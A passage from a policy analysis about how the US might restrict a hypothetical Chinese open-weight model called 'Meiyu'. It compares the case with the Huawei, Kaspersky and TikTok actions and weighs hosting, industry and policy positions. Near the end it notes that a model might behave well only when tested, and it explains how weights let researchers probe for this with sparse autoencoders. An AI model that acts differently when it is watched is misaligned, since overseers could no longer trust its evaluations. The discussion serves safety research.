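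In June 2019 FedEx sent back a Huawei phone that a technology magazine's London office had posted to its New York office, although Huawei's listing did not forbid the shipment. FedEx called this an operational error, but it also sued the Commerce Department, arguing that no carrier could check the contents of millions of parcels. A federal appeals court ruled against FedEx in 2022, accepting that BIS may penalise a carrier for assisting an illegal export even if the carrier didn't know about it. A model hub also distributes other people's goods, and it would find it harder than FedEx to claim that it couldn't inspect them.

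BIS softened the listing almost at once by issuing a temporary general licence on 20 May 2019, which let companies maintain existing Huawei networks and update existing phones. BIS kept extending the 90-day licence until August 2020. It helped small American phone companies in particular, because many ran Huawei equipment they could not replace quickly.

After Google's withdrawal, Huawei kept using Android's open source code, which is available to anyone, but it could no longer put Google's own software on new phones: the Play Store, Maps, Gmail and the background services that many other apps rely on. The Mate 30, which Huawei launched in September 2019, came without any of these, and that made it hard to sell outside China. Unlike the software on a typical Android phone, an open model is published almost in full.

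Huawei shipped about 240 million phones in 2019 and about 35 million in 2021. Losing access to Google's apps and services explains only part of the drop. In 2020, new US rules also stopped foreign factories from using American tools to make Huawei's chips, and that November Huawei sold its cheaper phone brand, Honor.

Huawei announced its own operating system, HarmonyOS, in August 2019 and put it on phones in 2021. Early versions could run Android apps. The version that dropped Android's code came out in October 2024, more than five years after the listing. By early 2024 HarmonyOS was on about 17 percent of new phones in China, slightly more than Apple's system, but it had made little progress elsewhere. So the listing led to fragmentation, but slowly and mostly inside China. Model hubs could split much faster, because a developer who leaves Hugging Face for ModelScope may only have to change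 a download address, while Huawei had to persuade thousands of companies to rewrite their apps.

### Journals, standards and a Swiss address

The listing also affected organisations that sold nothing to Huawei. IEEE, an engineering society registered in New York, publishes many of the main journals in electronics and computing. In late May 2019 it told its editors that Huawei employees could stay on editorial boards but could no longer handle or review papers. The export rules don't cover published articles, but a manuscript under review is not yet published, so a Huawei employee who reviewed one might receive controlled technology. A professor at Peking University resigned from two IEEE boards in protest, and the China Computer Federation suspended its cooperation with one of IEEE's societies. IEEE lifted the restriction on 2 June, after hearing from the Commerce Department.

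IEEE's worry had some basis in the law, and the episode ended within a week because the Commerce Department answered quickly. A volunteer who runs a mirror of a model hub could not count on as quick a reply.

Standards bodies waited much longer. In these bodies, engineers from rival companies agree on matters such as how a phone connects to a mobile network, and they explain unpublished technology to one another. After the listing, some American companies told their engineers to say nothing in meetings that Huawei attended, or to stay away. That gave Huawei more influence over the standards, which US officials had not intended. In June 2020, 13 months after the listing, BIS issued a rule that let companies share less sensitive technology with Huawei for standards work. Until BIS extended the rule to software and to other listed companies in September 2022, a Chinese company listed for some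 other reason could cause the same problem by attending a meeting.

The RISC-V Foundation, a Delaware corporation, re-registered as a Swiss association in March 2020 after members abroad worried that it might face restrictions, though it had faced none so far. The foundation looks after an open instruction set, the list of basic commands that a processor understands. Anyone can design a chip around this instruction set without paying Arm or Intel, and Chinese companies were among the foundation's most enthusiastic members.

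The RISC-V foundation's move to Switzerland is the clearest example of displacement in these cases, and it was unusually easy because the foundation mainly owned documents that were already public. Its American members remained under American law, and in 2023 members of Congress called for limits on their work with Chinese companies on RISC-V. If Hugging Face moved its registration to Zurich, it would still have American staff, American customers and, if it still uses the storage design it described in 2024, files in Virginia. It would also have to persuade NVIDIA to agree to the move if the purchase goes through. A new hub could start in Switzerland without these ties, but somebody would have to pay for the traffic.

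### Taking out the equipment

The Entity List did nothing to remove the Huawei and ZTE equipment that American phone companies had already installed. Congress set up a separate programme, usually called "rip and replace", that pays the companies to remove, destroy and replace that equipment.

The programme was short of money from the beginning. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved cost estimates of $4.98 billion, but Congress had provided $1.9 billion, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury* (2026) reports that carriers in the programme therefore got only about 39.5 percent of their approved costs at first. In December 2024 Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion, and the FCC has since repaid the loan with money from an auction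 of radio frequencies.

With full funding, carriers with up to 2 million customers had until 8 May 2026 to finish replacing their Huawei and ZTE equipment. By mid-June they had certified 53 of their 126 projects (42 percent) as complete. The December 2025 report listed only 13, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026). The money and the deadline evidently helped. Most of the other carriers got extensions. By the end of May, the FCC had approved about $1.49 billion in claims, 30 percent of the estimated total.

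The remaining delays are mostly physical. About 35 percent of the carriers that filed recent updates had trouble getting replacement equipment. About 15 percent were short of workers, a similar share blamed the weather, and 11 percent had problems with permits or access to sites, some of them on federal land. One larger applicant, Level 3, first received funding in 2025, covering less than 30 percent of its costs, and has until May 2027 to finish.

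### Kaspersky and the copies already installed

Commerce has so far issued only one final order against a single company under its ICTS powers, which are the powers that best fit a model hub. That order banned Kaspersky, and its wording is the closest precedent for an order against Meiyu. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) covers antivirus and other security software that Kaspersky designed, developed, made or supplied "in whole or in part". From 20 July 2024, Kaspersky could not make new agreements with Americans. From 29 September, it could not send them updates, and nobody in the United States could resell the software or build it into another product.

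An order on Meiyu with the words "in whole or in part" would probably cover the hobbyist's compressed copy and the retailer's merged version, since the Beijing lab developed most of both. Commerce said it included products that contain Kaspersky's code under another brand because their users are less likely to know where the code came from. The same reasoning applies to the retailer's shoppers. The Kaspersky determination is less clear about software given away for free. It forbids resale, integration, and licensing for either purpose. A hobbyist who reposts a free file is arguably doing none of these, so an order written for models would have to address free sharing.

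Under the Commerce Department's ban, people could keep using Kaspersky software at their own risk without facing legal penalties, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Department Prohibits Russian Kaspersky Software for U.S. Customers* (2024). The ban also exempted Kaspersky's purely informational training courses and reports on security threats.

The Kaspersky ban took two years and ten months. The Justice Department referred the case to Commerce in August 2021. Commerce subpoenaed the company in May 2022, gave it a preliminary decision in October 2023, considered its proposals for reducing the risk, and announced the ban in June 2024. Kaspersky had been selling the same kind of product for decades, whereas most open models stay popular for far less time than the case took. Commerce could avoid some of the delay with a rule for a whole class of models, but it would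 then have to define the class.

Kaspersky arranged to transfer its American customers to another company, Pango Group. On 19 September a Kaspersky software update began removing the program and installing Pango's UltraAV in its place, on nearly 1 million machines, according to SC Media's *Kaspersky automatically installs UltraAV, deletes itself on US machines*. Kaspersky had emailed customers beforehand, but many users said they never saw an email or had not understood that the new program would be installed automatically. The government had banned Kaspersky partly because its updates gave it so much power over other people's computers, and Kaspersky used that power to comply with the ban. The Beijing lab could not remotely replace installed copies of Meiyu in this way.

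Google went further than the ban required by removing Kaspersky's apps from its Play store worldwide and closing the company's developer account. TechRadar's *Google officially kicks Kaspersky antivirus software app off the Play Store* quotes a Google spokesperson, who said only that the removal was a result of the restrictions BIS had announced. Kaspersky called it "overinterpretation", since the ban had no legal effect on sales outside the United States. Kaspersky had a stake in the matter, but it was right about the text of the ban. Installed apps kept working and receiving updated virus lists, and other stores, including Samsung's, still offered Kaspersky's full range.

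A second reason for Google's decision may have been that BIS put three Kaspersky companies on the Entity List on the day of the ban, since a developer account might give a listed company some unpublished technology. But Hugging Face kept Zhipu's account open after a similar listing. Google may have acted differently because it faced an actual ban in its largest market and had little to gain from keeping one antivirus brand elsewhere. Closing an account also takes effect worldwide in one step, while blocking the apps in one country would have taken more thought. Google's decision is a reason to expect that, if the hub received an order about Meiyu that applied only to Americans, the user in Jakarta would lose the page too.

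Use of Kaspersky's products fell sharply, and most of the fall was outside the United States. In *The Aftermath of the Kaspersky Ban*, Umbelino and Olcott counted the organisations whose computers contacted Kaspersky's update servers. The number fell from nearly 22,000 worldwide in April 2024 to around 8,000 at the end of November. In the United States, 58 percent of the organisations stopped, but more than 1,000 were still connecting, including 19 government bodies. If close to 1,000 remained, about 1,400 American organisations had stopped, out of a worldwide fall of about 14,000. In Germany, which had only issued a warning, the number fell 69 percent.

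The figures come from employees of Bitsight, which sells this kind of monitoring, and they concede that researchers testing the servers may have made some of the connections. A forgotten copy on an old laptop would also count as use. The figures also can't show that the American ban caused the fall in Germany, where Russia's war in Ukraine had for more than two years given companies a reason to leave. But the timing suggests that the ban had some effect on buyers it didn't bind. An American order against Meiyu might well make a German bank nervous too.

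Nobody could repeat this study for an open model. Umbelino and Olcott could count Kaspersky's users because the program keeps connecting to the company's servers. A copy of Meiyu makes no such connections, so after a ban Commerce would have no similar way to find out whether 5 percent or 58 percent of American companies had stopped using it.

### Who switched off TikTok

The TikTok law, which Congress passed in April 2024, put the burden on other companies. Its text appears in a note to the U.S. Code's *Prohibition on transfer of personally identifiable sensitive data of United States individuals* (2024). It bars app stores from distributing or updating any app that TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, controls, and bars internet hosting companies from helping with either. Hosting expressly includes file hosting, which is most of what a model hub does. The Attorney General cannot enforce the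 law against individual users. For anyone else, the maximum penalty is $5,000 for each American who used or updated the app because of the violation.

TikTok had about 170 million American users, so the maximum was $850 billion. The design of the penalty matters as much as its size. In the earlier test for removal, *p* × *F* > *V*, the penalty *F* and the product's value *V* now both grow with the number of users, and the number cancels out. If a store earns *v* dollars from each TikTok user, removal pays when

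*p* > *v* / 5,000

If we assume, for illustration, that *v* is $2, the store should remove TikTok once it sees a 1 in 2,500 chance of paying the full penalty of $5,000 per user. TikTok's popularity doesn't change this threshold, because the app's value to the store and the penalty both grow with the number of users. If Congress wrote the same penalty into a law about models, and 20,000 Americans used Meiyu's page, the hub would be risking $100 million for a page worth $20,000 a year. It would break even at a 1 in 5,000 chance of paying the penalty.

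The law took effect on 19 January 2025, two days after the Supreme Court upheld it and the day before President Trump took office. President Biden's officials said they would leave enforcement to the next administration, and Trump had said he would "most likely" give TikTok another 90 days. Apple and Google removed the app anyway, which Axios' *TikTok goes dark and disappears from app stores* (2025) attributes to the size of the fines.

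Late on Saturday TikTok also stopped working for people who already had it. Bloomberg's *TikTok goes dark for US users, disappears from app stores* (2025) calls this TikTok's own choice and suggests it hoped a sudden blackout might lead its users to protest. The text of the law covers hosting companies as well as app stores, although WHYY's *TikTok restores service for U.S. users based on Trump’s promised executive order* reports that experts thought it required only that app stores remove the app. Allyn and Kim (2025), in *TikTok is back online in the U.S.*, report that the web-hosting companies were not confident they would escape prosecution. TikTok probably chose when to go dark, but it could not have stayed online for long without companies such as Oracle.

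### Marvel Snap

Other apps were blocked along with TikTok. Apple's list of blocked apps had 11 entries, according to heise online's *TikTok blocking egg dance*, including the video editor CapCut, the homework helper Gauth and the card game Marvel Snap.

Marvel Snap was made by Second Dinner, a California studio, and published by Nuverse, which belonged to ByteDance. Second Dinner said that the removal had surprised both it and Nuverse. PC Gamer's *Collectible card game Marvel Snap has been banned in the US* (2025) said it was unclear whether ByteDance or the app stores had acted first. Video Games Chronicle's *‘It’s a surprise to us’: Marvel Snap removed following US TikTok ban* (2025) described the ban as aimed squarely at TikTok and said it was unclear whether ByteDance could keep running other apps.

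The law covers any app that ByteDance operates, directly or through a subsidiary, and a publisher that runs a game's service very likely operates the game. The game's removal was therefore probably compliance, though it looked like over-compliance to players. The law's wording was more broad than vague, and people had failed to check who owned the publisher.

Second Dinner's position was a little like that of a US startup whose product contains a fine-tuned Meiyu. American developers had made the game and nobody had accused it of anything, but it disappeared because of a Chinese company it depended on. The game was playable again by 21 January, although it was still missing from the app stores and players couldn't buy anything in it. The studio planned to run more services itself and find another publisher, according to WN Hub's *Following a TikTok ban, Marvel Snap and Mobile Legends* (2025).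 A startup couldn't remove Meiyu by changing a contract and would have to rebuild its product on another model.

The law did not clearly cover ByteDance's own open-weight models, because it applies to websites and applications that ByteDance operates, and ByteDance does not operate weights that someone else has downloaded. A model hub's lawyer would still have had to consider on 18 January whether the law applied, given the penalty of $5,000 per user.

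### What it took to bring the apps back

TikTok was offline for about 14 hours. On Sunday morning Trump, still a private citizen, promised on social media to pause the law and protect companies that helped TikTok. Oracle and the delivery network Akamai restored service soon afterwards. ABC News' *TikTok thanks Trump after it begins restoring service to US users* (2025) reports that TikTok credited the president-elect with giving its providers the assurance they needed. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor quoted by Michigan Public (2025), thought the providers had "lost their minds".

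Apple and Google waited 25 days before restoring TikTok to their app stores on 13 February. Trump had signed an executive order on 20 January telling the Justice Department not to enforce the law, and on 30 January the department wrote to both companies to say it would take no action. Both wrote back. On 11 February, Attorney General Bondi replied to each company that the department was "irrevocably relinquishing any claims" over its conduct between 19 January and 5 April (Bondi, 2025). The letters covered all of ByteDance's apps, not just TikTok.

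Even this did not remove the risk. Allyn (2025), in *TikTok is back on the Apple and Google app stores*, reports that legal experts doubted whether a president could set aside an act of Congress. Allyn also notes that the government has five years to seek the penalties, longer than Trump's term. Senator Tom Cotton had warned that shareholders and state attorneys general might also sue. The standoff ended in January 2026, when a new, mostly American-owned company took over TikTok's US business.

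Oracle resumed serving TikTok in less than a day, while Apple waited almost a month, although both faced the same penalty under the same law. Oracle had more to gain by returning because TikTok was a large customer of its cloud business, while Apple could easily do without one free app for a few weeks. An inference provider with a big Meiyu customer is in roughly Oracle's position. A hub with three million other models is in a position more like Apple's, and would want the assurance in writing.

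Lawfare lists ten companies that received letters from the Justice Department about TikTok. They include the television maker LG, the phone company T-Mobile and Digital Realty, which rents out space in data centres, so the fear of liability had spread far down the chain. But all ten are large companies. A hobbyist with a compressed copy of a banned model, or a university with a small mirror, might not get a letter and would then have to rely on what officials said in public.

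### Is a Chinese model like a Huawei radio?

The House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party open their November report by saying the United States "has seen this movie before". In their account, a cheap foreign product spreads because it works, Washington notices too late, and removing it takes years and costs billions. Their main example is Huawei and ZTE, whose equipment the House intelligence committee warned about in 2012.

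Much of the comparison with Huawei fits. Chinese open models are cheap and good, companies have adopted them for the same practical reasons that rural carriers bought Huawei radios, and a company that has built a product around one will find it inconvenient to switch. The comparison is also fair on timing. Fourteen years after the 2012 warning, more than half of the small carriers' removal projects were unfinished.

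The comparison with the carriers is weaker on cost. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports the committees' warning that removing Chinese models would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. But the committees also say that replacing a single model can take months. If the retailer needed two engineers for four months to move its assistant from Meiyu to an American model, at $20,000 per engineer per month, the move would cost $160,000. It would take about 31,000 such projects to match the $4.98 billion that carriers needed. There may eventually be that many, but the engineers won't have to wait for permits, crews or better weather. Taxpayers would pay only if Congress chose to fund the work, as it did for the carriers.

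A larger difference is what the product needs once someone has installed it.

| Product | What it needs afterwards | What happened when Washington acted |
|---|---|---|
| ZTE's phones and network equipment | American parts, repairs and updates | ZTE's main operations ceased within 24 days |
| Huawei's network equipment | Spare parts and updates | A temporary licence let carriers maintain it until August 2020 |
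| Kaspersky's antivirus software | Frequent updates about new threats | Kaspersky replaced it on nearly 1 million US machines |
| TikTok | Servers and app updates | It went dark for about 14 hours |
| Meiyu on the retailer's own servers | Nothing from the lab | (Invented example) It would keep running |

In all four cases, the government could affect products already installed by acting on a company that still had to supply something, such as updates or spare parts. An antivirus program, for example, is nearly useless within months without updates. A downloaded model needs nothing more from a supplier. It answers as well in its third year as on its first day, although better models will have come out by then.

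A downloaded model is both safer and harder to remove than the committees' comparison implies. Much of the worry about Huawei and Kaspersky was that their governments could order them to change a product or cut off support after selling it. The Beijing lab can't do that to a copy on the retailer's servers. It could only have hidden something in the weights before release, which is a real but different worry, and the retailer can at least test the file. The comparison with Huawei or TikTok fits much better for Chinese models that people use through the lab's own app or API.

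The committees recognise part of the difference. They point out that workers can physically remove a radio, while a model can end up renamed inside other products, and they conclude that the stakes are higher this time. They are right that removal would be harder to verify. The FCC knows which carriers applied to its programme and can send inspectors to check them. In May it proposed a $14,000 penalty against one company for refusing to let inspectors in. No such list exists for Meiyu. A company could certify that it had deleted the model, and an inspector would have to take its word that no copy remained on an engineer's laptop.

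The committees advise acting early, which was clearly right for equipment because each radio a carrier didn't buy was one fewer to remove later. Preventing copies of a model would require acting before its release or during the few weeks when most people download it. After that, acting sooner could still keep American companies from building more products on the model, which would save some of them a few months' work later.

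## What companies and policy analysts expect

The committees' warning rests partly on what three American companies told them. Much of the debate about a ban relies on similar testimony from people who know the business but would also gain or lose from the decision. Their accounts of what they do now are more reliable than their predictions about what would happen after a ban.

### Three companies' accounts

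In April 2026 the committees wrote to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and in July they wrote to DoorDash. All three handed over documents and briefed committee staff, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The House Homeland Security Committee also lists classified briefings and closed roundtables with agencies, companies and academics among its sources. Lying to a congressional investigation is a crime, so the companies probably described their current use accurately.

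Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Anysphere built its main model, Composer 2, on a Moonshot model, but the public learned this only when an outside developer identified the base model. DoorDash's engineers downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, and the company approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families.

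DoorDash counted a model family once it had cost at least $5,000 to run, so the company may have spent as little as $125,000 on all 25, though it may have spent far more on some of them. Neither DoorDash nor Airbnb had paid a Chinese developer anything, so payments to the labs wouldn't reveal how much either company relies on Chinese models.

DoorDash estimated that it would need up to six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system. It said it could move most of its other uses almost immediately, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). If DoorDash is roughly right, a ban would seriously disrupt that one system and only briefly disrupt most of the others. But a company under investigation could have reasons to understate or overstate the time it needs, since a short estimate makes it look less dependent on China and a long one makes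 a ban look expensive.

The three cooperative companies are not a representative sample of American business, and the committees call the cases "illustrative, not exhaustive". The committees seem to have chosen companies whose use of Chinese models was already public. Airbnb's chief executive said in October 2025 that the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen, and the chairmen gave this as their main reason for concern, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). DoorDash's co-founder posted on 6 July that the company's code reviewer sent simpler work to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and harder work to Anthropic's Fable 5. The committees' letter arrived 25 days later, ComplexDiscovery notes. Other executives may therefore say less about the models they use.

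The investigation therefore reveals little about companies that quietly adopt Chinese models. Bresnick, an analyst quoted by Fortune (2026), worries more about cash-strapped startups than about large companies. None of the three runs a model hub, so their answers don't show whether a hub would over-comply.

The chairmen made 12 recommendations. They want a national effort to build American open-weight models, systematic testing of Chinese ones, a standard for recording where a model came from, and an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product. They would also bar Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, with a narrow waiver process for the federal ban. Representative John Moolenaar, one of the two chairmen, leads a committee set up to examine competition with the Chinese Communist Party, so he was likely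 to see the models as a risk.

### The industry letters

Two groups of companies wrote to the Trump administration in July. On the 22nd, 179 startups organised by the Little Tech Association said that denying them foreign models would "function as a tax on intelligence", according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump administration under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026). A broader industry letter followed on the 27th, signed by Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations, according to Sharma. Mark MacCarthy, who writes on technology regulation, gives the number of signatories to this second letter as 179 in Just Security, apparently confusing it with the first. He adds that OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon joined later.

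The larger group asked the government to let American developers keep using open models that are already available abroad, as long as the safeguards suit the risk, according to Just Security. The group also argued that AI may be safer if more people can test it, as happened with open-source software, according to CEPA, a think tank. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, notes in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that the group did not mention China.

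Most of the signatories had an obvious commercial interest. Nvidia sells chips that run anyone's models and is buying Hugging Face, Microsoft and Amazon rent out servers, and startups want cheap models. OpenAI's signature is more surprising because a ban would remove some of its competition. One of its senior staff, the former White House official Dean Ball, has separately favoured government guidance that would add regulatory risk to using Chinese open models, according to CEPA. An unnamed source told Axios that every three to five months, leading AI labs or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open models. Anthropic says it has never advocated such a ban.

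The letter is good evidence that a broad ban would meet organised opposition, and it identifies companies that could afford to challenge one in court. But it gives little indication of what they would do while the case was pending. None of them promised to defy an order, and Apple and Google removed TikTok on the day the law took effect.

Hugging Face has said even less about what it would do. Its account of using GLM-5.2 after the break-in doesn't cover which pages the company would delete if an order named Meiyu, and neither do its chief executive's remarks on Chinese state radio or Nvidia's promise to support every model builder. Its lawyers may not have decided, and a company has little reason to tell officials in advance how much it would concede.

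### Would publicity be enough?

The plan to make companies disclose their use of Chinese models would test whether embarrassment can deter them without a ban. Officials at the Treasury and the White House science office discussed it as a way to discourage use without angering industry or Beijing, according to a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne. Some officials already expected informal pressure to matter more than a ban. In July, a source told Axios that the combination of procurement rules, Entity List threats and public campaigns was "slower and more durable".

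The three companies in the House investigation have had several months of such publicity. Airbnb now says its AI "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models" and uses only a limited number of Chinese ones. That sounds different from its earlier phrase, "relying a lot", but Airbnb may have changed its description more than its software, since it was still using Qwen for tens of thousands of conversations a day when it answered the committees.

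Anysphere, which makes Cursor, looks like a better example of publicity working. *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cursor may drop Chinese models because of geopolitical risk, although no law requires it to. But SpaceX, which has bought Anysphere, develops its own AI models and may have wanted to replace Moonshot's anyway. According to Fortune, DoorDash planned to keep its most sensitive work with an American provider and send routine analysis to the cheaper Chinese models, which is a partial retreat at most.

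Remler predicted in July that the administration and Congress would "communicate their interest not to see U.S. companies adopting these models", according to Slashdot's *Lawmakers Probe Growing Use of Chinese AI Models In US Companies* (2026). They did, but in October the three most used models on OpenRouter were still Chinese. OpenRouter has customers in many countries, so American use could have fallen without changing that ranking. Mark Montgomery, of the hawkish Foundation for Defense of Democracies, expects persuasion to have little effect. He told Smalley that companies "will, as always, ignore security and safety issues" to save money.

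Whether a label makes a company switch models probably depends on the company's customers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Meiyu saves the US retailer $200,000 a year compared with an American model, and that the retailer earns $10 million a year in profit from people who shop on its website. The label would have to cost the retailer more than 2 percent of that profit before switching made financial sense, and most shoppers probably wouldn't read it. A software supplier with ten business customers could lose a far larger share of its profit if one of them had a Pentagon contract and its lawyers objected to the label.

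The retailer could also switch to an American company's modified version of Meiyu. Whether the retailer would still need the label would depend on how the rule defined a Chinese model. Thomson Reuters, whose news agency broke the story, says it has "substantially retrained" the Qwen model it uses. A rule would have to specify how much retraining is enough for a model to no longer count as Chinese.

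Remler thinks labels would be meaningless without published test results. Labels might still reduce use of the models, because some buyers would react to the word "Chinese" without seeing any evidence. A "name and shame" campaign relies on that reaction and would have less effect abroad. While Cursor was considering dropping Chinese models, the Indian AI company Sarvam was starting to sell them.

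### Five policies and their predictions

The table lists the expected effects of five policies. Their supporters rarely say what hosting platforms would do, so several entries are inferred from their arguments.

| Policy | Hosts | US users | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test Chinese models, then restrict some developers and uses | Cloud companies adopt testing standards before the law requires them | Sensitive users leave; others choose with better information | Allies accept limits backed by published tests |
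| Apply the same safety tests to every model | Offer whatever passes | Keep the Chinese models that pass | Could share an international testing body |
| Act only where someone still has control | Carry on much as before | Keep existing models; new Chinese ones arrive later or are weaker | Same as US users |
| Bar Chinese models from government work and critical infrastructure | Keep them out of government services | Contractors leave; others gradually follow if American models improve | Allies join if there is a good alternative |
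| Leave open models alone | Carry on | Choose on price and quality | Choose on price and quality |

Remler, who has no product at stake, supports the first policy. He wants CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to test Chinese models and publish the results, which he thinks would cost about $60 million a year if done regularly. The government would turn the tests into voluntary standards, then use its ICTS powers against particular developers, models or uses. When Remler led AI diplomacy at the State Department, CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but Commerce's leaders hesitated for months over the results.

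Remler expects cloud hosts to adopt the standards first, but that doesn't fit their record very well. Microsoft is the only major provider to have claimed publicly that it tested a Chinese model, and it now states in its documentation that models it does not sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft". The precedent Remler uses, a government guideline on protecting sensitive information, became binding when the Pentagon wrote it into contracts, and hosts may well wait for a similar clause.

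Remler acknowledges another difficulty with restricting by use, which is that code a startup writes may later end up with a defence contractor. He also wants the tests to measure whether a model shares a foreign adversary's ideology. That would invite a First Amendment challenge and might weaken his claim that restrictions based on tests would survive in court. Tests for backdoors, or for how easily an attacker can hijack a model, would be legally safer.

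He argues that a ban without published evidence would look arbitrary to allied governments. The Kaspersky case suggests that foreign buyers may need less persuading. The Commerce Department banned Kaspersky's software because of Russia's power over the company, not because of how well the software performed. Most of Kaspersky's German users still left, though the war in Ukraine may have been part of the reason.

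In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that special rules for Chinese models use safety as a cover for protectionism. He would require every sufficiently capable model, from any country, to pass tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control before entering the American market. In his view, China could hardly complain, because it already screens foreign models for political content. He also criticises Washington's voluntary review for apparently leaving out both American and Chinese open models.

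This could work for hosts if the tests were quick. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and released its weights on 27 July, so testers who moved as fast as CAISI did with R1 could have finished before the release. If a Moonshot model failed, a US hub could decline to carry it, but Moonshot could still publish it on ModelScope, and people in Jakarta would get it just as soon. MacCarthy also expects regulators to withdraw a model if later tests find a flaw, but withdrawal achieves little once the weights are out, as the deleted copies of Stable Diffusion show.

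The two testing proposals could differ in how many Chinese models they exclude. Remler says no Chinese model would come close to passing his standards, which would amount to a ban if he is right. MacCarthy's list of dangers is shorter, and some Chinese models might pass.

MacCarthy would have American labs take claims of copying to the International Trade Commission, which can exclude infringing imports. The commission probably couldn't stop a download, because a federal appeals court held in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015) that its authority covers physical goods and not files sent over the internet.

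Khawam's work on export controls points towards the third policy. If developers lose control of weights when they publish them, export controls should apply to what somebody can still withhold, such as chips or access to a closed model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, takes a similar position in Anthropic's reply to the industry letter. He argues that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not prevent attacks, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the attackers. He would instead restrict chips, crack down on large-scale distillation and require safety tests for all capable models. He opposes a ban that would help Anthropic, but his alternatives would also slow its Chinese competitors.

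The evidence on these chokepoints is mixed. Commerce got Fable 5 switched off in an evening. Chips have been harder to withhold. The White House says Moonshot obtained advanced ones directly and also used clusters in Thailand. The importance of distillation is also disputed. Nathan Lambert, quoted in Just Security, thinks the timing means Fable 5 probably had no effect on Kimi K3, despite the officials' accusation. If he is right, a crackdown would delay the next Kimi less than officials hope. Moonshot has created another chokepoint through Kimi K3's licence, which requires model-hosting businesses with more than $20 million in annual revenue to sign a separate agreement. Blocking sanctions would forbid them from signing it.

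The committee chairmen want stricter controls than the third policy but not a general ban. Their best argument is that companies have few American models to switch to. In the latest independent ranking they reviewed, the top American open model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. They expect dependence on Chinese models to grow if the US government waits.

A ban covering every Chinese developer would probably catch cases that existing rules miss. In October the Department of Homeland Security ordered DeepSeek removed from all federal civilian agencies' systems, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). A month earlier, Reuters had reported that a government website was using an Alibaba model to search proposed federal regulations. The DeepSeek order would not remove the Alibaba model, but the broader ban would if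 the agency knew its website was using it.

A procurement ban doesn't necessarily lead hosts to drop Chinese models altogether. AWS, which sells cloud services to the Pentagon, added Zhipu's models to its commercial catalogue after Congress barred DeepSeek from Pentagon work. A smaller provider that couldn't afford to run separate government and commercial services might drop the models.

American pressure can also sway other governments. According to Sharma, Malaysia launched what it called sovereign AI in 2025, a DeepSeek model running on Huawei chips, but retracted the announcement within a day under US pressure. The retraction did not stop anyone in Malaysia from downloading DeepSeek. Sharma thinks countries adopt such models for control as well as low cost, and that the US will need to offer its own open models on terms they can accept.

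Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House, oppose restricting open models. Huang says that people should use excellent open models wherever they come from. Sacks says that America will keep winning if it doesn't sabotage itself with "unnecessary rules", and accuses the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate their competition. Nvidia sells chips to the people who run open models, and venture capitalists tend to own shares in startups that want cheap models.

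Their prediction about users has held up well so far, since companies have adopted Chinese models largely for their price and quality. A warning from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand also gives them some support. She told Fortune that customers abroad will hedge by adopting Chinese or other foreign models if Washington can withdraw American ones at short notice. But leaving Chinese models unrestricted would not guarantee American companies access to the next release. Sharma argues that dependence comes from needing a supplier's next release, and Beijing may decide to keep that release within China.

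Supporters of open models also expect wide access to help defenders more than attackers. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely, especially in biology, where someone might make a virus quickly but a defence against it would take years. He wants testing before release to settle the question. Independent researchers can check the answer for a model that is already public only if they can still get its weights.

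## What safety and security researchers would lose

Researchers could still do some safety research on Meiyu without the weights. If the lab still offered the model through an API, they could send it ten thousand harmful requests and count how many it answered. But an API returns only text, sometimes with a few token probabilities, and some research requires examining the computations inside the model that produce an answer.

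### What an API hides

A model might learn to behave well only when it is being tested. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that ordinary safety training and attack testing work poorly against this kind of deception, which is one reason to study a model's internal activity.

When Meiyu reads a word, each of its layers produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. A researcher who has the weights can save these lists. Single numbers seldom mean much, so many researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each list *x* as a sum of patterns:

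*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

Each *d* is a pattern the autoencoder has learned, the *f* in front of it is that pattern's strength for the current word, and *b* is a constant. Training keeps nearly all the strengths at zero, so the researcher might have 50 active patterns to look at out of 50,000. If one of them is active whenever users ask about weapons, the researcher can turn it up or down while Meiyu is running and see whether the model starts or stops refusing.

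Other experiments involve changing the model. To find out whether some kind of training data makes Meiyu dangerous, a researcher trains two copies on datasets that differ in only one way. Some companies let customers fine-tune closed models through an API, but the companies can reject the data, and they keep the resulting weights.

Weights also let other people repeat an experiment. Anyone with files that match Meiyu's hashes can run the same test five years from now, whereas a company can change or retire a hosted model at any time. Outside experiments on Fable 5 had to stop for 18 days in June.

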